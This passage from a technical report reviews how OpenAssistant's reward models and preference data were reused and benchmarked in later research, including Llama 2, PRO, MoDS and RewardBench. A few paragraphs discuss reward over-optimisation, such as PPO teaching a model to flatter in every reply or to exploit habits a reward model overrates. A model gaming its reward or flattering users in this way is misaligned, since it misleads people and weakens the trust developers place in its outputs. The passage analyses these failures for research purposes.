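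Havrilla and colleagues also tested implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which learns from a fixed set of replies and can do without a reward model. They labeled each preferred reply +1 and each rejected reply −1, which worked better than using the reward model's scores. People preferred the ILQL models to the SFT models at least 60% of the time, and ILQL used a small fraction of PPO's compute. OpenAssistant's contributors discussed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which also skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Such methods don't rely on a reward model to score unfamiliar text. But with OASST1 as the only data, the assistant would still have learned from volunteers' strengths and weaknesses, not from its own mistakes.

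Kilcher and colleagues chose to work on the data and promised new rankings of replies from the project's own models. They do not appear to have released these rankings before the project closed in October 2023.

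## How others used and tested the reward models

The reward models stayed online after the project closed, and most of the outside work on them concerns one of the oldest, reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2, the second version of OpenAssistant's large DeBERTa model. OpenAssistant last updated it on 1 February 2023. A listing on Hugging Face, which hosts the model, shows 26,000 downloads around mid-2024. The model has 435 million parameters, so it runs on modest hardware.

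This reward model was trained on WebGPT answers, OpenAI's summary comparisons, synthetic pairs and Anthropic's feedback data. None of these came from OpenAssistant's volunteers, so outside results for the model are weak evidence of how useful the volunteers' rankings were.

### A baseline for Meta's reward models

*Llama 2* (2023), the paper on Meta's open chat models, compares the pairwise accuracy of Meta's reward models with that of several outside models. One was an OpenAssistant DeBERTa-v3-large. Another was GPT-4, which Meta prompted to choose the better of two answers.

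| Test pairs | OpenAssistant DeBERTa | GPT-4 | Meta's helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, helpfulness | 53.8 | 58.6 | 63.2 |
| Meta, safety | 53.4 | 58.1 | 62.8 |
| Anthropic, helpful | 67.7 | – | 72.0 |
| Anthropic, harmless | 68.4 | – | 71.0 |
| OpenAI summaries | 71.7 | – | 75.5 |
| Stanford's Reddit votes (SHP) | 55.0 | – | 80.0 |

The DeBERTa model scored within five points of Meta's on the Anthropic and OpenAI pairs, but did barely better than chance on Meta's pairs and on Reddit votes. It probably did better on the kinds of data it had seen in training. Meta doesn't specify which of the two large versions it tested, but the second had trained on Anthropic and OpenAI data, and neither had trained on Reddit votes.

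Meta's own pairs were also hard. People had compared replies by Llama 2-Chat, the model Meta was training, and the two replies were often about equally good. A reward model has to judge this kind of pair during PPO. Meta's helpfulness model ranked 80.7% of pairs correctly where raters had called one reply significantly better, but only 54.7% where they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. There is no such breakdown for the DeBERTa model, so it may have done reasonably well on the clear cases. Still, GPT-4, which also had no special training for the task, did about five points better than the DeBERTa model on the same set of pairs.

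### Training with the reward models and judging with them

*Rewarded soups* (2023) uses OpenAssistant's early models as PPO rewards. The paper proposes a cheap way to balance several rewards. Developers tune a separate copy of a language model on each reward, then average the copies' weights:

θ = (1 − λ) × θ₁ + λ × θ₂

θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two tuned copies, and λ sets the balance between them. For answering Stack Exchange questions and writing movie reviews, one copy of LLaMA-7B was trained on scores from DeBERTa-v3-base and the other on scores from ELECTRA-large. A third task, acting as a helpful assistant, used four OpenAssistant reward models, including the second DeBERTa-v3-large. The averaged models scored above a straight line drawn between the two copies' scores, and roughly matched a model trained directly on the average of two rewards. A developer could therefore choose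 the balance after training, without a new PPO run for each choice.

The reward models that trained the copies also scored the results, so the evaluation is circular. If PPO led the language model to develop a habit that DeBERTa-v3-base scores too highly, the test would count it as an improvement. This hardly matters for the paper's main question, whether averaging weights can trade one score against another, but the scores are no evidence that people would find the answers more helpful. Using four reward models gives limited protection, because they probably shared much of their training data and could make the same mistakes. The replies were also only 16 to 32 tokens long, about a sentence, which is too short for a useful answer to most technical questions.

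Meta had the same problem with Llama 2-Chat, which beat ChatGPT by a wider margin when Meta's own reward models judged the two than when GPT-4 did, although GPT-4 still gave the latest version a win rate above 60%. Meta also scored its models with a separate reward model trained on public preference data, and saw no sign that its main reward models' scores were drifting away from people's preferences.

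Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, used different OpenAssistant reward models for training and evaluation. Their method, PRO, trains a language model directly on ranked replies instead of using PPO. They added replies from Alpaca or ChatGPT to Anthropic's pairs and ranked the expanded sets with OpenAssistant's 1.4B Pythia model. They then used the 6.9B Pythia model to evaluate the trained assistants.

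PRO gives each reply a score s, the average log probability that the language model assigns to its tokens. For three replies ranked A, B, C, the basic ranking loss is:

loss = −log [ e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B) + e^s(C)) ] − log [ e^s(B) / (e^s(B) + e^s(C)) ]

The first term pushes A above both other replies, and the second pushes B above C. With scores of −1.0, −1.2 and −1.5 for A, B and C, the terms are 0.89 and 0.55. The full version pushes harder where the reward model's scores are further apart and adds the ordinary SFT loss on the best reply.

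The assistant trained on Anthropic's original pairs scored 55.35 on the 6.9B reward model. Adding one ChatGPT reply to each pair raised the score to 67.97, 4.85 points above the result for RRHF, a rival method for training on rankings, with the same data.

The 6.9B model is a better judge than the 1.4B model would have been, but the two aren't independent. They belong to the same family, and reward models of these sizes had largely agreed in OpenAssistant's own tests. The human ratings are therefore more informative. People preferred PRO to RRHF in 40% of cases, preferred RRHF in 22.5%, and called the rest ties. Song and colleagues also reported that people rated PRO's replies above the preferred replies in Anthropic's data, by 22.5% to 21.25%. These percentages fit a sample of 80 conversations, which would mean PRO won 18 and lost 17. GPT-4 favoured PRO much more clearly, by 55% to 41%.

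Another of Song and colleagues' experiments may be a sign of over-optimisation. With the Alpaca replies added, removing the SFT loss raised the judge's score from 58.72 to 59.71, while BLEU, a measure of word overlap with reference replies, fell from 22.11 to 18.29. A good answer can use different words from the reference, so lower overlap doesn't prove that the replies got worse. But they had included the SFT loss to stop the assistant from raising its reward-model score at the expense of text quality.

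### Choosing training examples

*MoDS* (2023) describes a method for picking SFT examples that uses the second DeBERTa-v3-large twice. First, the reward model scores every answer in a large instruction dataset, and the method discards examples whose answers score below a threshold. An algorithm then picks a small, varied set from the rest, and a language model trains on it. This model answers all the instructions that passed the first filter, and the reward model scores its answers. Low scores are supposed to mark instructions that the model can't yet handle, so the method adds a varied selection of these to the training set. Finally, the original language model, without the earlier fine-tuning, trains on the combined set.

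With this method, training 7B Llama 2 on 1,000 of Alpaca's 52,002 examples produced a better assistant than training it on the full dataset. Across five test sets with 1,030 prompts, GPT-4 rated the 1,000-example model's answer higher on 589 prompts and the full-data model's on 186, with 255 ties. In a second experiment, a model trained on 4,000 examples beat one trained on a mixture of 214,526. GPT-4 and ChatGPT judged the answers, so these results avoid the circularity of scoring a system with its own reward model.

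It is less clear how much of the gain came from the reward model. A rival selection method that didn't use one won 618 of the same 1,030 comparisons, with about 2,600 examples. The best evidence for the reward model comes from its second use: choosing 1,000 examples in the first round and then 3,000 that the model being trained seemed to need worked much better than choosing all 4,000 in the first round. *MoDS* reports no comparison without the first filter, so that filter's contribution is unknown.

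The first filter also applies one threshold to every prompt, although a reward model's scores for different prompts aren't on a common scale. In the paper's examples, a definition of economics scores 6.44, while the answer "11" to 2³ + 3² scores −3.09. The correct answer is 17, so the filter should drop "11", but the reward model may give low scores to answers that are just a number, in which case the filter would drop "17" too.

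### Results on public benchmarks

*RewardBench* (2024) introduced a widely used test for reward models, with 2,985 prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected reply. The paper includes the second DeBERTa-v3-large among its models. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA quote leaderboard scores for a 1.4B Pythia model trained on OpenAssistant data, almost certainly one of the project's own. It scored 70.0 overall and 88.5% on ordinary chat, but on Chat-Hard, where the better reply is harder to identify, it got 48.7%, slightly worse than guessing. This fits the suspicion that reward models trained on the volunteers' replies learned to spot large differences in quality but not subtle ones, though a 1.4B model may also lack the knowledge for the hard cases.

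RewardBench 2, the successor, is harder. For most of its 1,865 prompts a reward model has to pick the best of four replies, so guessing gets 25%. EvalForge's *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, the information page for a small reward model made in 2026, quotes the official leaderboard's results for OpenAssistant's second DeBERTa-v3-large:

| Part of RewardBench 2 | Score |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50.3 |
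| Factual accuracy | 38.5 |
| Safety | 36.7 |
| Focus | 27.7 |
| Following precise instructions | 26.9 |
| Ties (a different scoring rule, with chance well below 25%) | 12.0 |
| Average | 32.0 |

On EvalForge, the strong entries score between 61 and 84, and all of them are built on newer text-generating models. The old DeBERTa model performs close to chance on focus and precise instructions, and there is no reason to choose it as a general-purpose reward model today.

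Results for EvalForge's own model show that a single test can mislead. The model has 184 million parameters and was trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences supplied by a language model. It ranked 70.3% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly, compared with 60.1% for OpenAssistant's larger model. On RewardBench 2, OpenAssistant's model scored higher than EvalForge's, which averaged 25.3. Each model did better on the kind of data it had trained on than on unfamiliar data, as OpenAssistant's DeBERTa had in Meta's tests.

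Researchers still study the old models and build on them. *SEAL* (2024), which analyses systematic errors in alignment, lists the ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3-base reward models among its materials. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) compares several small models for predicting preferences. The most accurate, a DeBERTa-v3 reward model that appears to be OpenAssistant's second large version, ranked 83% of pairs correctly, compared with 74% for plain DeBERTa-v3-base. The OpenAssistant model is several times larger, which may explain some of the gap.

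### When an old reward model is still useful

A reward model with a poor benchmark score can still do an easier job, such as filtering a messy dataset. In RewardBench 2, the model has to pick the best of four replies that may all be fluent. A filter mostly has to remove wrong, empty or garbled answers, and it can improve the average even if it makes many mistakes. For example, if 20% of the examples are bad, and a filter discards 60% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones, the share of bad examples falls to 12.5%.

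The damage from the reward model's mistakes also depends on how strongly the system optimises for the reward model's score. Filtering a dataset down to half its size can at most double the share of any kind of example. Picking the highest-scoring of four sampled replies can make a given reply at most four times as likely. PPO has no fixed limit, and even the plain bread answer in the earlier example became about 22,000 times as likely. If a reward model overrates flattery, filtering makes flattery somewhat more common in the dataset, but PPO can lead the system to flatter in every reply.

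Mild selection doesn't protect against a reward model that has learned the wrong thing. The second DeBERTa-v3-large was trained on the synthetic pairs that OpenAssistant suspected of containing a pattern that gave away the preferred answer. If that pattern also appears in a dataset like Alpaca, which was also written by a language model, a filter could keep examples because they contain the pattern. On text unlike its training data, such as the pairs in Meta's tests, the model may be almost no better than choosing at random. Before using it, a developer could have people compare a few hundred pairs from the actual task and check how often the model agrees with them.

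### Reusing the volunteers' data

Wang and colleagues tested OpenAssistant's data rather than its old models. They trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on each of four openly licensed datasets and ran the results on RewardBench:

| Training data | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| OpenAssistant | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
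| Anthropic's feedback data | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
| HelpSteer | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |

OpenAssistant's data came second, behind NVIDIA's new dataset and ahead of both older alternatives. The model trained on it also scored nine points higher than the 1.4B Pythia model, which supports the training team's early conclusion that the base model matters a lot. However, the two models differed in training data as well as size, because OpenAssistant had mixed its rankings with outside data. NVIDIA's method also predicts numerical ratings instead of learning from pairs, and OASST1 contains volunteers' ratings of individual messages as well as their rankings. The score of 79.1 is therefore a result for the dataset as a whole, and not necessarily for the rankings.

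The comparison is also relevant to Kilcher and colleagues' explanation for their RLHF results, that the reward model had learned from human-written replies. Training on replies written by language models was evidently not enough to teach a reward model the subtle differences. The reward model trained on Anthropic's data, in which language models wrote the replies, did worse on Chat-Hard than the one trained on OpenAssistant's. The one trained on the original HelpSteer, in which a single NVIDIA model wrote the replies, did about as well as OpenAssistant's.

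HelpSteer2 did much better with only 10,681 pairs of replies. People wrote about 6% of these replies. Several language models wrote the rest, most of them newer and some much larger than the one behind HelpSteer. At least three people rated each reply, and NVIDIA discarded about half of the ratings, including those from raters who often disagreed with others. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), rose from 0.47 in the first round to 0.79 in the final data.

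HelpSteer2 had both stronger replies and more consistent ratings, so either could explain its lead. OpenAssistant's data also had a small part in the new dataset. NVIDIA needed earlier assistant messages without licensing restrictions for conversations with several turns, so it generated them with a model it had tuned on OpenAssistant's and Anthropic's conversations.
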